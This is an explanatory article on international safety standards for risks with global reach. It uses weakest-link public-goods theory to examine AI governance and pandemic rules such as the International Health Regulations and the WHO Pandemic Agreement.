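# Common international safety standards for risks with global reach

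## Why risks that cross every border call for a common standard

A common international safety standard is a safety requirement that several states adopt in the same terms. Some bind states in law, and others are recommendations that governments and firms follow by choice. Airline pilots, ship owners, nuclear operators and makers of refrigerants all work under such standards. Since a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments have also treated the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems as an international matter.

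Most accidents hurt people near where they happen. A bridge collapse harms the country whose inspectors approved the bridge, so that country has good reason to inspect the next one better. When a risk has global reach, the state whose rules failed bears only part of the harm. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion, and a safety measure would cut its yearly chance by one percentage point. The measure is worth $10 billion a year to the world, but only $200 million a year to a state that would suffer 2% of the damage. A government that counts only its own losses will reject the measure if it costs more than that.

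Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, applies this reasoning to bioterrorism in the first chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A pathogen released in one country would endanger all the others. Each country gets only a fraction of the benefit from its own prevention and cannot rely on its neighbours to stop an attack. Barrett therefore expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

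Safety from such a risk is a global public good because one country's benefit does not reduce another's, and nobody can exclude a country that contributed nothing. So every country is tempted to free-ride by leaving the effort to others. A national government can counter free-riding with taxes and regulations, but there is no world government to do the same to states. Barrett therefore concludes that international arrangements must be self-enforcing, meaning that states must find it in their own interest to comply.

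A country's neighbours depend on its protection level, meaning how much safety its rules and their enforcement deliver in practice. A strict law does little for people abroad if no inspectors enforce it.

### How states bind themselves, and to what

A treaty is a written agreement that binds, under international law, only the states that consent to it. A government usually signs the treaty first, which approves the text and signals that it intends to join. The state then ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, accepting it as law and becoming a party to it. Most treaties with many members enter into force only after enough states have ratified. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, but then declined to ratify it, which made Russia's ratification essential for the agreement to take effect.

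International rules normally bind only the states that opt in. Under the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), however, regulations that its assembly adopts bind every member except those that explicitly reject them. Under tacit acceptance, a similar procedure common for technical rules, a new rule binds every party that does not object by a deadline. Participation is still voluntary in both cases, but a government that does nothing is bound.

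Negotiators who agree on a goal long before they agree on duties often begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, creates institutions and leaves the detailed obligations to later agreements called protocols. Each protocol must be ratified separately. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, was adopted under the United Nations climate convention of 1992. A non-binding standard needs no ratification, but it may still gain force when a national legislature copies it into law, or when insurers and large customers insist on it.

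Harmonisation brings national rules into line with one another, to varying degrees. Identical rules make sense where people or machines from different countries must work together. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, air traffic controllers must be proficient in English as well as the local language, so that they always share a language with foreign pilots. A minimum standard is looser, because every state must meet it but any state may exceed it. Under mutual recognition, states keep their own rules but agree to accept each other's certificates as equivalent to their own. This is quick and cheap, but a state that recognises ten foreign certifiers has in effect adopted the standards of the least careful one.

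Some common standards hardly need enforcement because whoever conforms benefits. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to reduce accidents in traffic with its neighbours, and it needs no treaty to keep it from switching back. Minimum safety standards for global risks are harder to maintain without enforcement, because the state that conforms bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone.

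### Three ways in which national efforts add up

How hard it is depends on the way in which separate efforts combine. Economists had long assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Let xᵢ be the safety effort of state i, and X the safety that all n states enjoy. Then:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
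- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with the defence of a city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the combined work of its builders. If the wall varies in height, the city's defence depends on the lowest stretch. If the city has several walls, its defence depends only on the highest.

Barrett uses the same three rules to sort global public goods. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, because a tonne saved in one country counts as much as a tonne saved in another. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources commentary on the climate talks in Bali, gives asteroid deflection as the best-shot example, because one successful mission protects everybody. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because a virus that survives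 in one country can return to all the others.

The weakest-link rule can hold exactly for disease eradication. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* starts from R₀, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Transmission dies out in a country once the immune share of its population reaches 1 − 1/R₀. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the critical share is about 83%. The disease disappears from the world only if the immunised share reaches that level in every country, so 95% in one country cannot make up for 60% in another.

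The combining rule also changes each state's incentives. Suppose two states can each adopt a strict safety regime at a cost of 3 units, and that under the sum rule each strict regime gives each state 2 units of benefit. If both are strict, each ends with 4 − 3 = 1. If neither is, each ends with 0. If only one is strict, it ends with 2 − 3 = −1, while the lax state gets 2. Each state therefore does better by staying lax whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were strict. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and *International Cooperation* (Barrett 1999) points out that states without a common authority may be unable to sustain the better outcome.

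If the rule is instead the weakest link and nothing else changes, the same benefit of 4 arrives only if both states are strict. A state that expects the other to be strict will be strict too, since that gets it 1 and slacking gets it 0. A state that expects the other to slack will also slack, since being strict alone would lose it 3. Both outcomes are stable, so the task is to get each state to expect the other to be strict. Hirshleifer accordingly found that public goods fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and by more under best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported the predicted order in laboratory games. The players were individuals with small stakes who did not need a parliament's approval, so the result may not carry over to states.

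Best-shot goods are more likely to be provided than that ranking suggests. If one country would gain more from a good than the good costs, it will probably pay for it alone, which is why asteroid defence seems likely to be funded. Where no single country gains that much, as with vaccines for diseases that afflict only poor countries, countries wait for each other to pay.

The reassuring result for the weakest link depends on the states being alike. In Varian's model, when parties differ, each matches the others' effort only up to the level beyond which more safety is not worth its own cost. The party with the least to gain per unit of cost therefore determines everyone's safety. When all parties value safety equally but face different costs, the best level for the group depends on the average cost, but the level they choose voluntarily depends on the highest cost. Adding members makes this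 worse because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs.

Varian's remedy is a legal standard of due care, under which anyone who falls short and thereby causes a failure owes damages. The standard also gives the parties a focal point, an obvious level of care to settle on when many levels would be stable. A minimum standard set by treaty can give states the same kind of focal point, but it can seldom make them liable for damages, because no court has general power to make a negligent state pay for a global accident.

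Barrett is less optimistic than Hirshleifer about the weakest link, even among identical countries. In his eradication model, the last country with a disease would benefit the whole world by eliminating it, but weighs only its own benefit. By then, immunity abroad has already lowered its risk of importing the infection, which weakens its motive further. In some cases, the last country would rather not eliminate the disease even though eradication is best for the world.

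Smallpox eradication came close to failure. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) attributes the difficulty to the fact that some countries could not eliminate the disease without help from others. That help was an excellent investment, and Barrett's estimates of the ratio of benefits to costs run from about 90:1 to more than 400:1, depending on the paper. Yet in the programme's first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, before the 1991 fall of the government that was able to help isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts.

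In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett suggests that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for weakest-link goods, because these need every state to take part and a treaty binds only the states that consent to it.

### Ten states and one weak one

Few safety problems follow the pure weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, allowed for intermediate cases, where every contribution counts but the smallest count most. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats "weaker-link" situations as a family that includes Hirshleifer's rule as an extreme case. In everyday use, a weakest-link problem is any situation where everyone's safety depends mainly on the least protected member.

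An accident that could start in any of several states shows how this comes about. Let pᵢ be the chance that state i causes a global accident in a given year. The chance that no state causes one is the product of the separate chances of avoiding it, so the risk to everyone is

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for short.

Suppose nine of ten states are careful and each has a risk of 0.1% a year, while the tenth has a risk of 5%. The last column of the table gives the risk under a pure weakest-link rule, where the overall risk equals the worst state's risk.

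| Case | Each of the nine | The tenth | Global risk per year | Risk under a pure weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 5% | 5.85% | 5% |
| The nine halve their risk | 0.05% | 5% | 5.43% | 5% |
| The nine remove their risk entirely | 0% | 5% | 5.00% | 5% |
| The tenth matches the nine | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.00% | 0.1% |

If the nine careful states halve their risk, the yearly chance of an accident somewhere in the world falls by 0.42 percentage points. If the tenth state instead matches their current level of 0.1%, the chance falls by 4.85 points, more than eleven times as much. This would cut the chance of at least one accident in ten years from about 45% to just under 10%.

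When the individual risks are small, R is roughly their sum, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, so a cut of a tenth of a percentage point lowers R by almost the same amount in any state. The tenth state matters most because it has so much more risk to remove. Unlike in a pure weakest-link model, further effort by the nine still reduces R somewhat, and ten careful states together are about ten times as dangerous as one. The calculation leaves out what each improvement costs. If the tenth state's risk were very expensive to reduce, the nine might do better to reduce their own risks first, or to pay for the tenth's improvements.

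Multiplying the chances assumes that accidents are independent, so that a failure in one state does not change the chance of a failure in another. For AI this is doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance and education across the world (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. If a single shared fault caused the accidents in all ten states, they would tend to happen in the same year. With each state's own risk unchanged, the chance of at least one accident in a year would then fall towards that of the riskiest state, 5%, which is the pure weakest-link result. But a bad year would hit several states at once and leave fewer of them able to help.

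The formula also assumes that a local failure becomes a global one. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, argues in a report whose launch ICT4Peace co-hosted that a single regulatory failure in one jurisdiction could affect the entire international system. A local failure would have to go through several steps to have that effect. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the initial failure, its spread, and the failure of attempts to stop it, and insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. So pᵢ has to be the chance of an accident that spreads globally despite attempts to stop it, which is smaller than the chance of any accident and much harder to estimate.

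### Moving to laxer rules

Strict rules in nine states may push a dangerous activity into the tenth, or into an eleventh that had none of it before, which the table does not show. Moving an activity to a place with laxer rules is called regulatory arbitrage. Bengio and colleagues include it among the problems that are harder for countries to address without strong international coordination, but they do not say how many AI firms have moved for this reason.

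A difference between two countries' rules leads to arbitrage only if three things are true. First, the stricter rules must cost the firm more than moving would. Shipowners can change a ship's country of registration on paper, and have long done so to sail under flags of convenience, but a nuclear power station has to stay near its customers and cooling water. Second, the firm must be able to sell from the new location into the markets it left. AI is a difficult case here because developers frequently deploy in one jurisdiction a system they built in another. A market-access condition targets this second point by admitting a foreign product, carrier or ship only if it meets the common standard. Third, the host state must be willing to accept the activity.

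When a group of countries tightens its rules, costs rise for its own industry and competitors elsewhere gain sales, which Barrett calls trade leakage. The risky activity can therefore grow abroad even if no firm relocates, and part of the safety gained at home is lost.

Competitive lowering of standards is a different process, in which governments relax their rules, or decline to tighten them, to attract or keep business. This happens only if firms respond to differences in rules, governments believe that they do, and the business at stake is worth more to a government than its own share of the added danger. As a rough measure, in the two-state example under the weakest-link rule, a state that matched its strict neighbour came out ahead by 1. If laxity also brings in foreign business worth 2, slacking becomes the better choice, and an arrangement that would have held without enforcement now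 needs it.

Countries compete for more than firms. Bengio and colleagues write that governments increasingly see AI development as economically and strategically important, and may have to choose between advancing it and adopting safety measures that slow it, particularly if other countries do not seem to be adopting comparable measures. Even a mistaken belief that a rival is lax is enough to create this pressure, so a common standard helps here only if states can check that others are following it.

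Punishing countries that defect is also difficult, and it gets harder as the membership grows. Barrett's example of an easy case is pollution in the Great Lakes, which only two countries share. If Canada stops cleaning up, the United States can credibly threaten to stop too. In an agreement with a hundred members, abandoning the shared effort because one has left would harm the other ninety-nine more than the one that left. The remaining parties to the Kyoto Protocol, for example, went ahead without the United States.

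### The case against one rule for everybody

Bengio and colleagues present these arguments for international coordination alongside its drawbacks. They write that coordination constrains national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different kinds of regulation, and can involve long negotiations among countries whose priorities and values differ. It can also take away the flexibility that countries need to fit rules to their own institutions and economies. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether coordination is necessary, where, and in what form.

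The objection from sovereignty is partly about who decides. Barrett otherwise favours more cooperation, but doubts that the world would be better off without sovereign states, because peoples want different things and any central authority would favour some over others. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, argues that the theory of public goods works for outcomes that nearly everyone recognises as good whatever their moral views, but misleads when a writer uses it to present his own moral judgement as a universal interest. Anomaly is criticising Barrett's case for worldwide bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. By this test, a common standard against pandemics or runaway AI systems is easier to justify than one on what a chatbot may say.

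Countries also differ in means. A uniform rule that costs a rich state very little may take a large part of a poor state's health or science budget, and the poor state may sign it but fail to carry it out. Its law then matches everyone else's, but its level of protection does not improve. The smallpox campaign sent money to address this problem, but the funding was always insufficient.

Countries could also settle on the wrong rule. A standard can persist even when everyone would gain from changing it, because no user gains by changing alone; Barrett cites the argument that the QWERTY keyboard is one example. The danger is greater with AI because the technology moves faster than the evidence about it. Several governments decide which models need risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Bengio and colleagues warn that such thresholds may be becoming less effective,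 because developers can now improve results by using more computing power when the model is in use. At the Geneva launch of the Strategic Foresight Group's report, the group's president nonetheless proposed that countries agree on a computing threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. A single parliament can amend such a threshold in a year or two, but changing it in a treaty may require the consent of every party.

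A shared rule can also spread errors. If every country applies the same safety test and it misses a dangerous fault, no regulator will be using a different method that might catch it. Differences between national rules provide some insurance against this, in addition to what governments learn by comparing results.

Defenders of common standards answer that much of this objection applies to identical rules, but not to minimum standards or required outcomes. The Strategic Foresight Group itself rejects uniform regulation in favour of shared definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and joint responses. A minimum standard leaves each state free to do more and to try other methods beyond it. A rule that sets an outcome, such as a maximum failure rate, lets each state choose its own method, so states can keep experimenting and need not all adopt the same mistaken method.

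An outcome rule avoids only some of the drawbacks of a common standard. Poor states must still meet the minimum, and negotiators must still agree on what it is. The rule also depends on being able to measure the outcome. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, as engineers in older safety-critical industries often must. Until they can, an AI standard will mostly have to prescribe procedures such as tests and reports, which again reduces the variety of methods.

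The ten states must also choose how strict to make the minimum standard. Suppose the tenth state would refuse a limit of 0.1% but accept one of 0.5%. Holding out for the stricter limit leaves the global risk at 5.85%. If the states adopt the weaker limit as a minimum and the nine careful states keep their own risk at 0.1%, the global risk falls to 1.39%. But if the nine treat the new limit as a target and relax to 0.5% themselves, the global risk falls only to 4.89%.

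## Pandemics and the International Health Regulations

Infectious disease was one of the first risks for which governments agreed on a minimum standard. The current standard is the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members adopted in 2005, two years after severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) had spread to more than two dozen countries and territories. Under the previous regulations, a government had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report the new SARS virus. The 2005 Regulations cover any event that might endanger people in other countries, whatever its cause.

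The Regulations bind every WHO member that does not reject them in time. WHO counted 196 parties in its *International Health Regulations (2005)*, including all 194 of its members at the time. Few safety rules of any kind have reached so many states, but the Regulations have done much less to equalise protection levels.

### What states must build and report

Annex 1 lists the core capacities that every state must build. Local health workers must be able to notice unusual illness or deaths and report them at once. Regional officials must be able to confirm the report and start control measures. The national government must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours and send specialists to the site at any hour.

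States originally had until June 2012 to meet this standard. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, they could obtain extensions of up to four years if they reported their progress to WHO every year. By late 2014 only 64 of the 196 parties had told WHO that they had the required capacities. WHO must help any state that asks, but the Regulations came with no fund to pay for laboratories or staff.

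A government that learns of a suspicious event puts it through a decision instrument in Annex 2. Even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
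- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, Article 6 obliges the state to notify WHO within 24 hours. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause would normally qualify on the first two questions. But the 24 hours run from the official assessment, which can't happen until a clinic has recognised the outbreak. A country with weak laboratories can therefore comply fully with Article 6 and still report an outbreak months after it began.

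WHO may act on press reports and other unofficial sources without waiting for a government to notify it. It may ask the government concerned to verify the reports, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. At the end of December 2019, WHO staff came across a notice from Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked China for details on 1 January 2020 and received them on 3 January. If an event is serious enough, WHO's Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and may declare a public health emergency of international concern, followed by recommendations that are not binding.

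States report on their capacities every year by scoring themselves on a questionnaire. Since 2016 they have also been able to invite a Joint External Evaluation, in which experts from other countries and international organisations visit for about a week and score each capacity from 1 to 5. WHO has published the report of one such mission, to South Africa in September 2024. These evaluations are voluntary, and a low score brings no penalty, but at most embarrasses a government or helps it persuade donors.

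### The Ebola epidemic in West Africa

The external evaluations grew out of the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016. The first known patient was a small child who fell ill in a Guinean village in December 2013. Doctors in the region had never seen Ebola, and its early symptoms resemble those of more familiar diseases. Laboratories did not identify the virus until March 2014. By then, people had carried it to other parts of Guinea and towards the borders with Liberia and Sierra Leone.

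Delay is harmful because an unchecked outbreak grows exponentially. If new cases double every four weeks, a twelve-week delay makes the outbreak eight times as large when the response begins. By the end of the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO had counted more than 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Seven other countries recorded cases, including Nigeria, the United States and Spain.

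Guinea's weak surveillance thus exposed its neighbours first and then countries much farther away, an example of the weakest-link problem. The harm that followed depended on which country the virus reached. In July 2014 an infected traveller flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of well over ten million people. Nigerian health workers, many of them from the country's polio programme, traced nearly 900 contacts and ended the outbreak after 20 cases. A hospital in Dallas had far more money but sent an infected man home with antibiotics, and two of its nurses later caught the disease from him.

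The Regulations also failed at WHO itself. WHO knew about the Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but its Director-General did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. Better laboratories in Guinea would have removed the first three months of delay, but might not have shortened the five months that followed.

### Penalties for reporting early

A government may recognise an outbreak and still hesitate to report it. Let L be the loss it expects from foreign travel and trade bans, b the benefit it expects from reporting early (such as outside help), and d the chance that the outbreak will come to light anyway. Reporting brings b and costs L. Silence costs L with probability d. A government that considers only these quantities reports if

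b − L > −dL, or equivalently b > (1 − d)L.

Suppose that bans would cost $500 million and that a hidden outbreak has an even chance of being discovered. For the government to gain by reporting, the benefits of doing so must then exceed $250 million. If the chance of discovery were 90%, they would need to exceed only $50 million. This calculation is crude, because a government caught hiding an outbreak may also face harsher bans and lose the trust of its own people. Even so, reducing the bans, making concealment harder, or rewarding the country that reports would each encourage governments to report.

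WHO can use unofficial sources, which makes it harder for states to conceal outbreaks. To limit travel and trade bans, Article 43 allows states to take stricter measures than WHO recommends only if no reasonable alternative would be less disruptive. A state that significantly disrupts international traffic must also give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot force it to.

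This restraint did little to protect South Africa when it reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain had suspended flights from South Africa and five nearby countries. The United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries from 29 November. Omicron was already in Europe when the bans began. Dutch scientists soon found it in samples taken before South Africa reported it to WHO, but the United States did not extend its ban to the Netherlands.

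Lauren Paremoer, a political scientist at the University of Cape Town, complains that South Africa received "no benefits, only blowback" for its warning. In her opinion piece *Africa should protect the value of its pathogen data* (Paremoer, 2026), she counts both the travel bans and poor access to vaccines as part of the penalty.

One episode cannot show how often governments stay silent for fear of bans, and silence is hard to observe. South Africa itself kept reporting. Daily Maverick's opinion piece *Hantavirus shows wisdom of South Africa’s position on pathogen access* (2026) says that when a cruise ship with hantavirus on board docked in the country in 2026, South African scientists promptly sequenced the virus and officials sent data to WHO. A country with strong laboratories and a free press may have little to gain from concealment, since the news would come out anyway. Concealment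 is a greater worry where governments have more control over what their scientists publish.

### Did better-prepared countries fare better against COVID-19?

The case for Annex 1 rests on the assumption that measured capacities translate into protection. COVID-19 provided a test of this because countries had already been scored in both the Joint External Evaluations and the Global Health Security Index. The security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, with the United States first at 83.5 and New Zealand 35th at 54. By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded about 2,500 COVID-19 deaths per million people and New Zealand about 10.

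Early comparisons across many countries were almost as discouraging. Haider and colleagues (2020) compared both scores with reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the external evaluations, so countries with better scores tended to report more deaths. Once the analysis included the share of people aged 65 or over and other factors, neither score predicted deaths. The scores also did little to predict how quickly a country detected its first case, which depended mainly on its exposure to travel from China. Aitken and colleagues (2020) likewise concluded that the Index predicted the burden of COVID-19 "in the opposite direction".

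Differences in age and reporting can explain why better-prepared countries reported more COVID-19 deaths, so the pattern is not evidence that preparation causes deaths. Rich countries, which tend to be better prepared, have older populations, and older people were far more likely to die of the disease. Rich countries also test more people and record causes of death more reliably, which raises their official death counts. WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years. Governments had reported only 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths.

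Two later studies tried to correct for these distortions, with different results. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators estimated total infections, including unreported ones, in 177 countries up to 30 September 2021. They also adjusted the death rate among infected people for age and other factors. Neither preparedness score had a meaningful association with infections or with this adjusted death rate, but infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another. If the link was causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections.

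Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used excess deaths, which do not depend on anyone diagnosing COVID-19. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected from its age structure, then compared this ratio with the country's Index score, controlling for income. With this measure, higher scores were associated with lower mortality, with a regression coefficient of −0.21. But the result appeared only with excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, and not with those from WHO or *The Economist*. Many poor countries keep incomplete death records, and modellers fill the gaps partly by using other facts about the country. If those facts are related to preparedness, the model can introduce some of the association that the researchers then find.

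So the perverse early correlation was probably an artefact of age and reporting, while the evidence for a protective effect is suggestive at best. Laboratories and emergency plans help only if leaders use them and citizens cooperate, which neither score measures well. All these studies also count deaths inside each country, whereas the argument for a common standard concerns the danger a country poses to others through late detection or failed containment. National death rates are a poor measure of that danger. Strict border controls, for example, can keep a country's own deaths low without helping to stop an outbreak that starts there.

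### The 2024 amendments

In response to COVID-19, governments amended the Regulations under the opt-out rule while also negotiating a separate treaty. Disputes over money, equity and compliance nearly blocked the amendments, which the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopted on the last day of its 2024 session.

The amendments add a level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, above the existing international emergency. The Director-General can declare one only if a communicable disease is spreading widely across several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid international action across whole governments. Because high risk is enough, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before these harms occur. During COVID-19, WHO had no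 formal category above the emergency it declared in January 2020, and many governments acted only in March, when its Director-General began to use the word "pandemic".

Each state must also designate a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. Before the amendments, a state needed only a contact point for communicating with WHO, and that contact point might have no power over other ministries. According to a summary by Medicus Mundi, a network of health organisations, states must also help one another build core capacities and give developing countries access to finance. A new Coordinating Financial Mechanism is to identify gaps and match them with existing sources of money, but states do not have to pay it a fixed contribution.

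A committee of all the parties will oversee implementation. It will advise and assist states but has no power to punish them. *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (NUS Centre for International Law, 2024) suggests that the changes could gradually raise core capacities but that it is too early to know. The old Regulations also required states to build these capacities, and many missed every deadline. The new committee may make failures more visible, but any improvement will have to come mostly from the financing.

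The opt-out rule brought the amendments into force quickly. WHO (2024) notified governments of them on 19 September 2024, and most had ten months to reject them. Four states had until 19 March 2026 because they had refused an earlier amendment that shortened this period. By WHO's count, the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 parties. The other 14 had either rejected them or still had time to decide.

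The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying that they threatened its sovereignty, and Italy also refused them. A state that rejects an amendment remains bound by the earlier version of the Regulations. Refusal is not always permanent or hostile, since a government may object only because its parliament needs more time. The amendments took effect in Canada only on 19 May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a critical article from the partisan outlet Rebel News.

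### The Pandemic Agreement as a bargain

The separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, took more than three years to negotiate. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that a committee of the Assembly approved it on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the next day. Unlike the Regulations, it will bind only states that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

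Much of the Agreement adds little to what the Regulations already require. The text that WHO (2025) adopted requires states to strengthen their health systems "within the means and resources" at their disposal and to draw up prevention plans as resources allow. States assess their own readiness, with technical support from WHO on request. These obligations set no minimum standard, because a poor state can comply without reaching any particular level of protection. The wording on technology transfer is also discretionary. Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* attributes this to rich countries' efforts to protect their industries.

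Article 12 sets up a new exchange in which countries that find a dangerous pathogen will quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and manufacturers that use the system will share the resulting products. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they are made. Manufacturers are to donate at least 10% of their production, and WHO can buy the rest of its share at affordable prices.

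The percentages apply only to manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO. If manufacturers worldwide made 100 million vaccine doses a month and all of them had signed, WHO would receive 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. If the signatories made only 40% of the doses, it would receive 8 million. During COVID-19, the international vaccine scheme COVAX had delivered its billionth dose by mid-January 2022, when people worldwide had received about 9.5 billion. Full participation in Article 12 would have given WHO about twice that share, and the doses would have come earlier.

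The bargain has a precedent in influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that a foreign company had used one of its strains to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework under which manufacturers that use flu samples from these laboratories sign contracts promising products or other support. Paremoer gives a similar example from Ebola. Regeneron developed its drug Inmazeb using sequence information from a Guinean patient in 2014 and earned substantial revenue from public funds, but Guinea received none of the benefit.

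In the earlier inequality, benefit-sharing raises b, the value a country gets from reporting, but only if governments believe the vaccines will arrive. It also rewards countries for finding pathogens, but it does nothing to restrain travel bans, so South Africa could suffer the same losses again after a future report.

### Why the annex is holding up the treaty

Article 12 leaves the details of this system to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and nobody can sign the Agreement until the Assembly has adopted that annex. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2026), a publication of the Geneva Graduate Institute, calls this an uncommon feature in international law. Under a framework convention, states usually join first and settle the details later. That order would have required developing countries to accept duties on surveillance and prevention before they knew what they would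 receive in return. Delaying signature preserves their bargaining power, but it also lets a dispute over one article hold up the rest of the Agreement.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex. The Assembly then gave them another year, according to Buder's (2026) *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a report for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. In July 2026, the African states and the European Union (EU) each presented a model. Both sides want a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO to handle physical samples, and a permanent identifier on each sample so that others can trace its use. They differ mainly over genetic data and over when a user must promise something in return.

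| Issue | Africa Group's federated model | EU's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data are | In the country of origin or a regional centre; users run their analysis there and take away only the results | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| Sharing outside the system | Not allowed | Allowed on terms that the parties agree |
| When obligations begin | When the user gets access | Depends on the type of user and on whether there is an emergency |
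| What manufacturers sign | An agreement with the data holder and a contract with WHO | Binding terms that vary with the case |

The Africa Group wants universities and public laboratories, as well as companies, to sign contracts. It works closely with the Group for Equity, 33 mostly developing and emerging countries that include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. More than 80 states, mainly from these two groups, submitted draft contracts in December 2025. These states want vaccines and treatments early in an outbreak, before it becomes a pandemic, and they want users of the system to contribute money to improve surveillance. At the opening of the November 2026 talks, Indonesia said on behalf of the Group for Equity that no country wanted its response to depend on charity (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

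The EU and other industrialised countries accept binding contracts in principle. But they argue that if every researcher must take on full obligations at the outset, research will slow down, small firms will struggle and many users will bypass the system. Bypassing is a serious difficulty because scientists already publish sequences on platforms such as GenBank, an American database that anyone can use without registering. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome, without needing a sample from China.

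At the November talks, Pakistan replied that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries share more readily when they can see what they get in return. *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, which speaks for the African states, had argued in July that parallel channels would preserve the arrangements that failed during COVID-19. The Africa Group also denies that its model would be slow, citing a European genomic project covering 22 countries that, it says, answers similar queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That project handles planned research under stable conditions, and a new network might be slower during an outbreak in a country with few computing facilities.

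Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to medicines, proposes dropping the link between pathogens and products. Governments would instead let a company register or sell pandemic products only if it had signed an access agreement with WHO (Cullinan 2026, *Pandemic Talks*). This condition would cover firms that obtained their sequences elsewhere, which neither model reliably does. It would work only if governments enforced it under pressure, and in a pandemic few would refuse an effective vaccine because its maker had not signed.

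Manufacturers have been cautious. When negotiators settled the main text in April 2025, David Reddy, head of the industry federation IFPMA, called it "a starting point" (Dawn, 2025). The federation has also said companies need patent protection and legal certainty before they will invest in risky research. Manufacturers' consent matters because Article 12 relies on contracts, and a company that finds the terms too costly may not sign.

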